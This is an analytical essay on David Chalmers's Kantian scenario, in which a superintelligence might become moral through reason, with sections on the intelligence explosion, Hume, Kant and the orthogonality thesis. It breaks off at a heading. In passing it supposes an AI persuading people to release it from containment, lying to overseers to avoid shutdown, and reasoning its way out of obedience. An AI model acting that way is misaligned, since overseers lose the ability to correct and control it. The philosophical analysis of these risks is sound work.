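# Chalmers's Kantian scenario for a safe intelligence explosion

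## The 2010 paper and the question of what a superintelligence would value

Chalmers's Kantian scenario is the hypothesis that machines far more intelligent than people might also be far more moral, and so benign, if Immanuel Kant was right that reason leads to morality. The philosopher David Chalmers raised it in 2010 but did not endorse it. He was more sympathetic to David Hume's view, on which a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want anything at all. But he was not certain, and he thought the disagreement between Hume and Kant might matter a great deal in practice.

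The scenario takes up only a few paragraphs of Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). The 59-page article is mostly about whether superintelligent machines will come at all, how people might keep some control over their arrival, and whether a person could survive a transfer from brain to computer. The first question needs some explaining because the scenario is about what happens to morality while intelligence rises very fast.

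### Good's idea and Chalmers's argument for it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

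Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion", which is often discussed alongside it. Suppose processor speeds double every two years and machines as intelligent as people take over the design work. After the first doubling, the designers themselves run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, although physical limits would prevent this in practice. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers uses "singularity", a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, to mean only the intelligence explosion.

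His contribution was to turn Good's few sentences into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

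1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

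Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters." A defeater, in his sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems. The definition doesn't cover a lack of capacity, so the argument fails if machines turn out to be unable to build better machines. If it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivially true. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people deciding against building AI+ or an AI+ working out that a more intelligent successor would be bad for it. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain.

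Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He later gave the second argument a smaller role. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to critics, he took up Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's worry that even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, any beings who ask how hard it is to produce will live where it did evolve, so their own existence is weak evidence of the difficulty.

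The second premise rests on the observation that engineers can usually improve the method that produced a piece of software. Brain simulation is an exception, because beyond a certain point improving it only makes the simulation more faithful to the brain. But Chalmers expects that brain simulation would help researchers find a method they can extend.

The third premise contains Good's idea and most of the argument's difficulty. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s, which is greater than 1. Chalmers assumes that a system δ times as intelligent as its creator can design a system at least δ times as intelligent as itself, which he calls a proportionality thesis. If it holds, the nth system is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. With gains of 10% per generation, intelligence passes a hundred times the starting level at the 49th generation.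 Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 21% above the starting level, too small an increase to be called an explosion.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this objection, and Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every step to be at least as large as the first. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether a next system that meets this requirement will exist, and Chalmers accepts that a critic can still question this.

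Economists have since put the problem in a form that people can try to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model progress in AI as a pair of feedback loops. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve them, and C the capability of the resulting AI. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With computing power and human labour held fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself only if

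$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of the next one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1, because the easy ideas are found first. The second term measures the new feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. On this model it follows only if the second term is large enough to make up for the first, and stays large when computing power, data or human judgement runs short. If the sum is below 1 and the elasticities stay constant, A keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. This weakens Chalmers's claim that AI++ will arrive "soon after" more than his claim that it will arrive at all.

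Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity G that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and any other capacity H that people care about. G "loosely tracks" H if, for every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that any system with more than x of G has more than y of H. Small gains in H may need enormous gains in G, but enough G guarantees any level of H. If G explodes and loosely tracks H, then H explodes too. Strict tracking is more demanding because it requires H to rise by at least the same factor as G whenever G rises.

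Chalmers acknowledges that whether H goes along with G must be asked separately for each H. Intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom. Happiness is a harder case. He doubts that better designers would be happier, and finds it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems, though this would help only if they chose to create them.

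### Publication and reception

Chalmers had been thinking about intelligence explosions since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The article grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and appeared the following year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Until then, most discussion of the subject had been on internet forums and in popular books, and Chalmers wanted to bring philosophers and scientists into it.

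The journal ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on the paper, with contributors including nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, and Chalmers replied in 2012. By his rough count, four commentaries wholeheartedly predicted a singularity, another eleven or so were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright. He was not entirely pleased with how people had disagreed, because only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with his premises in detail.

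Most commentaries on Chalmers's article did not focus on the Kantian scenario. About twelve dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity, or AI, at all. Only three, by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson and Roman Yampolskiy, dealt mainly with how to steer a singularity towards a good outcome, which is the part of the article that discusses Hume and Kant.

### How close an intelligence explosion is now

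AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, under human direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed, based on its own measurements, to have an "automated research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to accelerate by itself, each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been around 9%, though it is rising. In November, the non-profit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no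 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate properly. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is probably real and getting stronger, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself yet.

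### Why the values of a superintelligence matter

Chalmers uses "values" to mean a system's goals, desires and preferences taken together. He admits that describing a superintelligence this way may be anthropomorphic, since it could be too foreign for these words to fit, but he adopts the working assumption that they do.

Chalmers cares about values because intelligence brings power. In a world with AI++, events may depend largely on what the AI++ values. The values of the earlier AI+ matter too, because it will tend to build successors that share them. If people create an AI+ that values scientific progress, they can reasonably expect a future with a lot of science.

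Chalmers thinks that a powerful system with the wrong values would bring disaster, at least by human standards, even if those values included no ill will. His example is a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist. In the long run, he says, we should not expect humans to survive alongside it. He doesn't explain why at this point, but he later notes that people and machines may compete for the same space and energy. A neutral system would have no reason of its own to leave any for us. Even if a system valued human life, but only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among many, humans' chances would be "at best unclear".

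Chalmers considers containing an AI instead of relying on its values. He recommends running early AIs inside a simulated world with no way out as a precaution, but he does not think this would hold a superintelligence. People must observe the system to learn anything from it, and a system that understood human psychology well enough could behave in ways that would persuade them to release it.

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to worry less about values. He argues that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values, which is roughly how people with very different aims already live together. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. I think this reply is convincing for a single dominant superintelligence. It is weaker if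 power is spread over many systems that need laws to deal with one another, although those laws would still have to cover humans to protect us.

### Hume and Kant

Until this point in the article, Chalmers has mostly treated intelligence and values as independent, so you can't predict what a system will want from how intelligent it is. He traces this assumption to Hume. On the Humean view, as Chalmers summarises it, a system can be as intelligent and rational as one likes and still have arbitrary values. However clearly the science-loving machine reasoned, it would not have to care about people, and it would not be making a mistake if it didn't.

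Three later terms help state the view more exactly. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Scientific progress might be the machine's final goal, while it wants electricity only because laboratories need it. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at choosing means to whatever goals one has. A Humean can agree that a superintelligence would be very good at this, but would add that its final goals do not come from this skill. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it is compatible with some being more likely than others and with designers influencing which one they get.

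Chalmers observes that discussions of AI tend to assume a Humean design, which separates goals from reasoning about facts and means. He grants that engineers can build such systems, at least limited ones. But he doesn't find it obvious that every AI would work this way, or that humans do.

Kant held that some values are more rational than others. On this view, practical reason, or reasoning about what to do, can judge ends as well as means, so a sufficiently rational system might reject its designers' goals as irrational. This alone doesn't determine which goals the system would prefer, but Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers draws on this stronger claim to suggest that an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it.

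## From intelligence to a morality explosion, step by step

Chalmers gives two Kantian arguments at the end of his section on constraining the values of AI systems. The conclusion of the weaker argument is that intelligence limits what a system can value. The conclusion of the stronger one is that superintelligent machines would be moral. An objection can defeat the stronger argument without defeating the weaker one.

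The weaker argument doesn't mention morality at all:

1. Intelligence and rationality are sufficiently correlated.
2. Rationality constrains values.
3. Therefore intelligence constrains values.

The stronger argument adds Kant's claim that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers offers it as an illustration of how more intelligent systems might end up with better values. In full, it runs:

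4. There will be an intelligence explosion, and it will produce AI++.
5. Intelligence correlates with rationality.
6. Rationality correlates with morality, so that a fully rational system is fully moral.
7. Therefore a morality explosion will accompany the intelligence explosion, and AI++ will be "supermoral" as well as superintelligent.
8. A supermoral system is benign.
9. Therefore AI++ will be benign.

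Chalmers doesn't number these steps. He also doesn't defend premise 8, saying only that we can "presumably" expect supermoral systems to be benign. This leaves open whether the morally best course would always be good for humans.

Premise 2 divides Kant from Hume only if it means that reason rules out some final goals because of what they aim at. Nearly everyone, including Humeans, accepts that reason places some limits on values. A Humean can agree, for example, that it is irrational to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. But that limit only concerns how preferences fit together, and a machine that wanted scientific progress and didn't care whether humans existed could easily meet it.

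The word "sufficiently" in premise 1 matters too. In statistics, a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and two strong correlations in a row can add up to none. If intelligence correlates with rationality at *r*, and rationality correlates with morality at *s*, then the correlation between intelligence and morality can lie anywhere in the range

$$rs \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

If *r* and *s* are both 0.7, the range is −0.02 to 1, so intelligence and morality might not go together at all. If both are 0.9, the lowest possible value is 0.62. Chalmers isn't using "correlation" in this technical sense, and he drops the word "sufficiently" when he turns to morality. But his argument has the same structure: rationality links intelligence to morality, and the argument works only if both connections are strong. He also warns, earlier in the article, that abilities that go together in humans may not do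 so in artificial systems. So even if more intelligent people are more moral, premises 5 and 6 could still fail for machines.

In this passage Chalmers talks about constraint and correlation. He doesn't say that the values of intelligent systems would converge, though later writers often describe the Kantian view that way. According to *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, Kantians believe that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes opponents of the orthogonality thesis who might expect a superintelligence to "converge on reasonable final goals".

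Convergence is a much stronger claim than constraint. If reason ruled out cruelty, one machine could still devote itself to music and another to mathematics. The Oxford University Press essay grants that it can seem ridiculous to expect machines designed to make paperclips, fight wars and prove theorems all to want the same things. That is a reasonable objection to convergence, but it doesn't affect the argument from constraint. Even convergence only requires the machines to agree about morality, and they could do that while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

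### Better values, less control

If intelligence constrains values, then according to Chalmers, more intelligent systems might have better values than the systems that built them. But he thinks people would also find it harder to control what later systems value, because a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

Suppose designers make the first AI+ honest and obedient, and it tries to pass both traits on to its successor, AI++. If reason supports honesty but not unconditional obedience, AI++ will stay honest and stop obeying. Chalmers mentions other ways values could be lost between generations. A crisis might force an AI+ to build a powerful successor before it can get the successor's values right, or the building process might have unforeseen effects. More careful engineering would make these accidents rarer, but it might not stop a system from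 reasoning its way out of obedience, since such a system would not be malfunctioning.

It's unclear whether people should welcome this. Chalmers distinguishes between how good an outcome is for a particular person and those they care about, and how good it is from a neutral standpoint. If AI++ replaced human values with better ones, the outcome could be better from a neutral standpoint but worse for the people who held the old values.

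Although Chalmers doesn't say so, the Kantian view also makes the intelligence explosion in premise 4 somewhat less likely, at least if early systems have bad values and can foresee what better reasoning would do to them. One obstacle he takes seriously is that an AI+ might realise that creating a successor is against its interests. On the Kantian view, an AI+ with irrational values would have a good reason to think so, unlike one with reasonable values, since a more intelligent successor would probably abandon the irrational values.

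### Four ways the argument could fail

Chalmers follows the argument with four reservations, which take him three sentences. He doesn't say which step each of them threatens.

He begins with the possibility that a machine could be intelligent without being rational. This would undermine premises 1 and 5, and how likely it is depends on what "intelligence" means. In his main argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, so that he doesn't have to settle whether machines really understand anything. This measure works well for an argument about how powerful machines will become, but a system could behave in superintelligent ways without ever considering whether its goals were worth having. The Oxford University Press essay describes a "myopic" machine that is extremely efficient at satisfying its desires but has no rational sophistication. Such a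 machine could be very dangerous, and Kant's thesis wouldn't apply to it even if he was right about rational beings.

Kant might also have meant by "rationality" something that already includes morality. Premises 5 and 6 might then use the word in different senses. If being rational partly consists in respecting other people, premise 6 is nearly true by definition, but premise 5 then means that more intelligent systems respect other people more, which is the point in dispute. If "rationality" only means skill at reasoning about facts and how to achieve goals, premise 5 is easy to accept but premise 6 becomes doubtful. The argument needs a kind of rationality that more intelligent systems reliably have more of, and that leads to morality without presupposing it. A Kantian can fully accept this reservation, because even if Kant's ethics is correct, a morality explosion might not follow.

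Or values might depend on intelligence without tracking morality. This view is consistent with the weaker argument but rejects premise 6. Suppose every sufficiently intelligent system comes to care only about understanding the universe for its own sake. Intelligence would then constrain values, but the result would be a machine that wants scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. Chalmers uses such a machine as an example of a system whose creation people should not expect to survive. The weaker argument therefore doesn't establish safety by itself.

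The Kantian claims might also be false. If no final goal is more rational than any other, premises 2 and 6 are both false and both arguments fail. Critics who reject only premise 6 still have to accept the drawback that Chalmers describes. Better reasoning might lead powerful systems to reject the values people gave them without making them moral. This would be worse for designers than if Hume were right, because on his view designers can give a system bad values by mistake, but better reasoning will not lead it to reject good ones.

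Premise 6 has another gap, which Chalmers doesn't mention. He treats "a fully rational system will be fully moral" as equivalent to the claim that rationality correlates with morality. But Kant's thesis covers only fully rational systems, and AI++ need not be fully rational. It only has to be far more intelligent than any human. Kant's thesis allows that a system slightly short of full rationality could be far from fully moral. To get from the thesis to premise 7, one has to assume that a nearly fully rational system will be nearly fully moral.

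### Leaning towards Hume

Chalmers doesn't argue for his leaning towards Hume or put a probability on it, although he does give a rough probability for human-level AI by 2100. So it is hard to tell how likely he thought the Kantian scenario was.

Chalmers doesn't seem to have relied on the Kantian scenario afterwards. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he does not return to Kant when he discusses how to steer a singularity. He tells Hanson, who wanted to rely on laws and contracts, that people would still need to make sure the AI systems had suitable values and motives. If he had expected reason to correct a machine's values, he would have had much less cause to insist on this.

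Another of Chalmers's comments bears on what a supermoral machine might be like. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had imagined superintelligent beings who leave ordinary philosophical questions behind, and Chalmers noticed that they seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself liked best. By the same reasoning, Chalmers joked, AI++ systems will certainly be dualists, as he is about consciousness. He thought they were more likely to have philosophical insights of a kind that nobody has anticipated. He was not discussing ethics, but the same mistake is just as easy to make there, since people tend to imagine a supermoral machine that agrees with them.

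Chalmers takes the dispute further only on how engineers might build an AI. In footnote 20 of the article, he questions whether every AI would have a Humean design, which keeps goals separate from reasoning about facts and means. He adds that it isn't obvious that such designs are an effective route to AI at all.

The doubt about an effective route matters because it weakens a Humean argument. Humeans can point out that engineers can give a simple program any goal they like. But if such designs fail before they reach human-level intelligence, the engineers' freedom to choose goals is little evidence about AI++. Even then, the Kantian would need to support premise 6.

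Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *General Purpose Intelligence*, even though he is defending the orthogonality thesis. Some AI systems have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and choose the action they expect to score best. He says the thesis is trivially true for these systems, because programmers could replace the formula without changing how the system plans and predicts. But neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no separate formula to replace, so he argues for orthogonality in those cases on other grounds.

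Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so the question in footnote 20 applies to them. If a network has no separate place for its goals, learning new facts or skills might change them. Its values would then depend on its learning, so it would not be Humean. But it would not necessarily be Kantian either, because the changes need not make its values more rational, let alone more moral.

### Would morality explode?

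The formal definitions earlier in Chalmers's article provide a good test of whether "morality explosion" is the right phrase, though he doesn't connect them with the Kantian passage. Morality would explode along with intelligence if intelligence loosely tracked it, meaning that enough intelligence guaranteed any level of moral quality. A correlation would not be enough, because the guarantee allows no exceptions. If wicked systems could exist at every level of intelligence, however rare they were, intelligence would not loosely track morality.

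Loose tracking avoids the problem with chaining two correlations. If rationality loosely tracks morality, then for any level of morality, some level of rationality guarantees it. If intelligence also loosely tracks rationality, some level of intelligence guarantees that much rationality. So intelligence loosely tracks morality. This is probably the best way to make the stronger argument valid, but it makes premises 5 and 6 much harder to defend.

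Chalmers gives no numerical example for morality, so this one is invented. Let intelligence *G* be 1 for humans and grow by 10% per generation, so that it passes 100 at the 49th generation. Let moral quality *M* also be 1 for humans, and suppose it depends on intelligence in one of two ways.

| Generation | Intelligence *G* | *M* if *M* = √*G* | *M* if *M* = 2 − 1/*G* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
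| 10 | 2.59 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 2.59 | 1.85 |
| 49 | 107 | 10.3 | 1.99 |
| 97 | 10,350 | 102 | 1.9999 |

In both cases, any gain in intelligence brings some gain in moral quality. If *M* is the square root of *G*, *M* passes 10 at the 49th generation and 100 at the 97th, and it has no ceiling. A system needs an intelligence above *y*² to guarantee a moral quality above *y*. So intelligence loosely tracks morality, and morality explodes. The tracking isn't strict, because a 10% rise in intelligence raises moral quality by only about 5%.

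If *M* is 2 − 1/*G*, it rises with intelligence but never reaches 2, so no amount of intelligence would produce a system twice as moral as a human. Morality and intelligence are then correlated, but there is no morality explosion. Early results might not reveal this, because the curve with the ceiling is ahead for roughly the first ten generations. People who watched their machines become steadily more moral over that period could easily expect too much of later ones.

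Kant's thesis seems to fit the curve with the ceiling better. If a being can be *fully* moral, there is a limit to how moral it can be, since a being that always did what was right could not do better. But this is more of an objection to the word "explosion" than to the hope for safe machines, whose moral quality doesn't need to increase forever. If a level of 1.5 were enough to make a machine safe, a ceiling of 2 would not be a problem.

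Whether there is a ceiling also depends on the scale. In Chalmers's definitions, a scale measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, though he adds that one might also require the amounts to mean something. Without that requirement, one could replace the *M* that never reaches 2 with 1/(2 − *M*), which puts every system in the same order. But 1/(2 − *M*) equals *G*, which has no ceiling, so morality explodes after all. Chalmers notices a similar problem with intelligence, and he answers that a measure of intelligence has to agree well enough with our intuitive one. It is less clear that this answer works for morality, because most people can say which of two acts is worse, but few would understand what it means for one person to be 1.6 times as moral as another.

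Another problem is that, under loose tracking, moral quality could fall for several generations of AI+ and begin to rise only once intelligence is high enough. Chalmers expects disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ has the wrong values at any point, so a morality explosion might come too late to prevent one.

Chalmers also allows tracking relations to hold within only one type of system, such as a particular family of designs. This weaker assumption is sensible for his main purpose, because one line of self-improving systems is enough for an intelligence explosion. But if better reasoning made one family of AIs moral but not another, there might be some supermoral AI++ systems and some very dangerous ones. For the Kantian scenario to be safe, every powerful system would have to be of the right type, or the moral ones would have to be able to restrain the rest.

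### Being able to act morally, and doing so

The formal argument is about capacities, and a system can have a capacity without using it. A doctor who knows how to cure a disease also knows a good deal about how to make someone ill, and whether she cures or harms depends on what she wants. In a footnote about obstacles to the singularity, Chalmers says that someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable.

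Whether a more intelligent system becomes more moral depends on its motives. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites this part of the article, describes Kantian traditions as holding that higher intelligence goes with a better understanding of what is moral and a better ability to act morally. A system could have both without wanting to use them. For example, it might understand human suffering in great detail and be able to relieve it, but spend its time on physics instead. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the argument for risk from superintelligence assumes that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Better moral understanding and ability would not refute that assumption. Dung similarly notes that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence knowing which goals are morally adequate.

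Chalmers can set motivation aside in his argument that capacities will explode by adding "absent defeaters" to the conclusion. Not wanting to build a more intelligent successor then counts as a defeater, so it doesn't make the conclusion false. The same qualification would ruin the Kantian argument. If a lack of moral motivation counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that AI++ will behave morally unless it lacks the motivation to, which a Humean can accept.

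Chalmers distinguishes being happy from being good at creating happy systems. If designers chose to create happy systems, happiness might increase either in the main line of descent or in what he calls a line of offshoots. The same distinction applies to morality. A more intelligent AI+ might well be better at creating moral systems, because it would understand both morality and AI design better than people do, but it wouldn't have to be moral itself.

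But an AI+ would have to want to create moral systems. One that already cared about morality would have an obvious reason to do so. One that cared only about science might create a few trustworthy assistants if they were useful, while its own successors kept its values. The moral machines might then have very little power. So an explosion in the capacity to create moral systems is more plausible than an explosion in moral conduct, but it would leave people dependent on what the most powerful systems wanted.

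The Kantian answers that reason can itself move an agent to act, so an agent that saw what morality required and felt no pull towards it would not be fully rational. If that is right, premise 6 is indeed about conduct. But premise 5 must then be the stronger claim that greater intelligence brings the motive to act on moral reasons as well as the ability to recognise them.

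## The Kantian case that reason requires morality

Chalmers states Kant's view in a sentence or two and doesn't explain how Kant reached it. Kant made the argument in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he set out to find the supreme principle of morality and to show that it binds every being with reason, whatever else that being is like. The command not to lie, he wrote, is valid "not merely for human beings". He therefore refused to base morality on human nature, human feelings or anything else we learn from experience. This is why his view bears on machines. If he had based morality on sympathy, his view would give no reason to expect moral behavior from a machine that felt none.

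### From a will to a duty

Kant distinguishes conforming to a law, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, from acting on one's *idea* of a law. A rational being can do the second, and Kant calls this ability a will. Since it takes reasoning to get from a principle to an action, he concludes that the will is simply practical reason. A person's *maxim* is the principle she actually acts on.

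A *hypothetical imperative* tells an agent what to do if she wants something. Kant says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as hypothetical imperatives, because each achieves its purpose perfectly. A *categorical imperative* would command an action regardless of what the agent wanted. If there are any moral duties, they must take this form, because an agent still has a duty after she stops caring about its purpose.

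Kant thinks he can derive the content of a categorical imperative from this definition. The imperative can't depend on anything the agent happens to want, since that would make it hypothetical. Without such conditions, the only requirement left is that the agent's maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone. Kant concludes that you should act only on maxims that you can at the same time will to become universal laws.

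Kant's best-known example is a false promise. A man needs money and knows that he can't repay a loan, but nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money and promise repayment, knowing that it will never come. Kant grants that this might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life, but then imagines the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in need makes such promises. Nobody would believe them, and lenders would laugh at them. The man's plan depends on people trusting promises, but the law would destroy that trust, so he can't will both together. According to Kant, people who break a duty want the rule to stand for everyone else and to make an exception for themselves.

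An AI system that lied to its overseers to stop them from switching it off would fail the test in the same way, because the lie works only if overseers generally trust what AI systems tell them. The system might try to avoid this by describing its maxim so narrowly that the law would cover only machines with its own serial number. Kant can answer that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, not a description made up to pass the test.

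Another of Kant's examples is less reassuring. A man who is doing well asks why he should help people in hardship. Kant admits that humanity could survive if everyone thought this way, but he says that nobody can will it, because anyone who did would deprive himself of help he might one day need. A superintelligence may not expect to need anyone's help. Kant's second formula doesn't depend on this expectation. It requires treating every rational being as an end in itself and never merely as a means, and Kant adds that one must never act against such an end. A machine that turned the world's farmland into laboratories would violate this formula even if it had no use for the farmers. Kant considers the two formulas fundamentally the same, but the second is much more useful for human safety.

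### Whether the law binds everyone, and who obeys it

So far Kant has only described what duty would be if it existed, as he says himself. He leaves the argument that it does exist to the last part of the book, where he starts from freedom. A being that reasons about what to do can't regard its judgements as the product of outside influences, because it would then have to credit them to some impulse instead of to its reason. So whenever it deliberates, it must think of itself as free, even if it can't prove that it is. A free will must still follow some law, because a will that followed none would be impossible. It can't take that law from outside, so it has to give the law to itself. Kant thinks the only law it can give itself is the categorical imperative, since any other would get its content from something the agent happened to want. He concludes that a free will and a will under moral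 laws are the same.

Kant noticed that this looked circular, because he might have assumed freedom only in order to reach morality. He answered that people regard themselves from two standpoints. They are subject to natural causes as part of the world the senses reveal, but as reasoning beings they belong to a world the senses don't reveal, where they are free.

Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant seemed to reverse the order. Awareness of the moral law now comes first and reveals freedom. Darwall's lecture notes, *History of Modern Ethics*, quote the passage in which Kant says that people infer their ability to act from their sense of duty. Kant calls awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and says that no deduction can prove the law. Most commentators conclude from this that he had given up his 1785 argument, although some dispute it.

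The difference matters for Chalmers's scenario. If the earlier argument works, any machine that deliberates about what to do is subject to the moral law, whatever else is true of it. If Kant has only the fact of reason, he starts from an awareness that he believes humans have. To extend his conclusion to a machine, someone would first have to show that the machine has this awareness too.

Even the earlier argument shows only that the law *applies* to every rational being, and humans often break it. To get from there to good conduct, Kant needs what he calls a holy will, which reason determines without exception and which therefore chooses only what reason recognises as good. His example is God. It makes no sense to tell such a being what it ought to do, because it already wills it. Humans need commands because their inclinations (desires that depend on the senses) pull them in other directions.

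The claim that a fully rational being would be fully moral comes from Kant's idea of a holy will, and it is nearly true by definition. Chalmers worried that Kant's "rationality" might already include morality, and in a holy will it does. The claim doesn't explain how a being could come to have such a will.

On Kant's view, a machine could be free of every bodily appetite and still be no closer to a holy will than a greedy person is. Without hunger or fear, it may have no inclinations for reason to overcome. But if designers have trained it to pursue scientific progress, its goal came from somewhere other than its own lawgiving. Kant calls this *heteronomy*, a term he applies to every will that takes its principle from an object it wants, however lofty the object, and even to the pursuit of perfection.

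### Kant on intelligence without morality

Kant did not expect intelligence alone to make anyone good. He opens the main text of the *Groundwork* by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. He says that understanding, wit and judgement are desirable in many ways but can become extremely evil if the will that uses them isn't good. He says the same about self-control and calm reflection, adding that a villain's coolness makes him both far more dangerous and more abominable.

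In the preface, however, Kant writes that theoretical reason, which works out what is the case, and practical reason, which works out what to do, can in the end be only one and the same reason put to different uses. If so, one might hope that whatever improves a machine's physics would also improve its ethics. But he says in the same passage that he can't yet show this unity. He also thinks that even the most ordinary understanding can easily reach a high degree of correctness in moral matters, whereas reason runs into contradictions in pure theory. An ordinary person therefore already has most of the moral insight she needs, and far greater intelligence would add little. People go wrong mainly by not acting on what they know. Kant says that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when shown examples of honesty and kindness, but his inclinations prevent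 it. Greater intelligence wouldn't obviously help him overcome them.

Kant's 1795 essay on perpetual peace contains his most famous case of intelligence without goodness. He claims that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. They need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions, without having to improve morally.

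Applied to AI, this supports something like Hanson's proposal to rely on law instead of shared values, and it has the same limit. A devil far stronger than all the others combined would have no selfish reason to accept the constitution.

Kant comes closest to describing a superintelligence in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). The book distinguishes three predispositions in human beings. *Animality* covers drives such as self-preservation and needs no reason. *Humanity*, in a special sense, covers the self-love that compares one's own happiness with other people's, and it uses reason only in the service of other motives. *Personality* is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself. In the footnote, Kant denies that having reason guarantees personality. The most rational being in the world, he says, might still need objects of desire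 to move it. It could reason perfectly about how to satisfy its desires as fully as possible, and about the means, "without ever suspecting the possibility" of a moral law. He adds that if the law were not given to us from within, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it or win our will over to it.

The being in Kant's footnote closely resembles Chalmers's science-loving machine, and Kant considers it possible. This is hard to reconcile with the *Groundwork*, where he seems to hold that every rational being with a will is under the moral law. The easiest solution is to say that the being has reason but lacks a will in the full sense, because its reason can't move it without help from some desire. If so, a Kantian who wants a morality explosion has to explain why rising intelligence would give a machine the capacity to be moved by reason alone. Kant doesn't explain this, and tests of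 how well a system plans or predicts wouldn't detect that capacity.

The same book raises a problem for the idea that machines would become moral by degrees. Kant denies that a person can be good in some respects and evil in others, because she either has made the moral law her highest principle or hasn't. He allows that people look like mixtures when we judge them by their conduct. But if we apply the stricter standard and judge by the highest principle, a series of machines couldn't become good gradually. At some point one of them would have to change that principle, and it isn't obvious why being slightly more intelligent than its predecessor would cause the change.

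### Korsgaard's argument from agency

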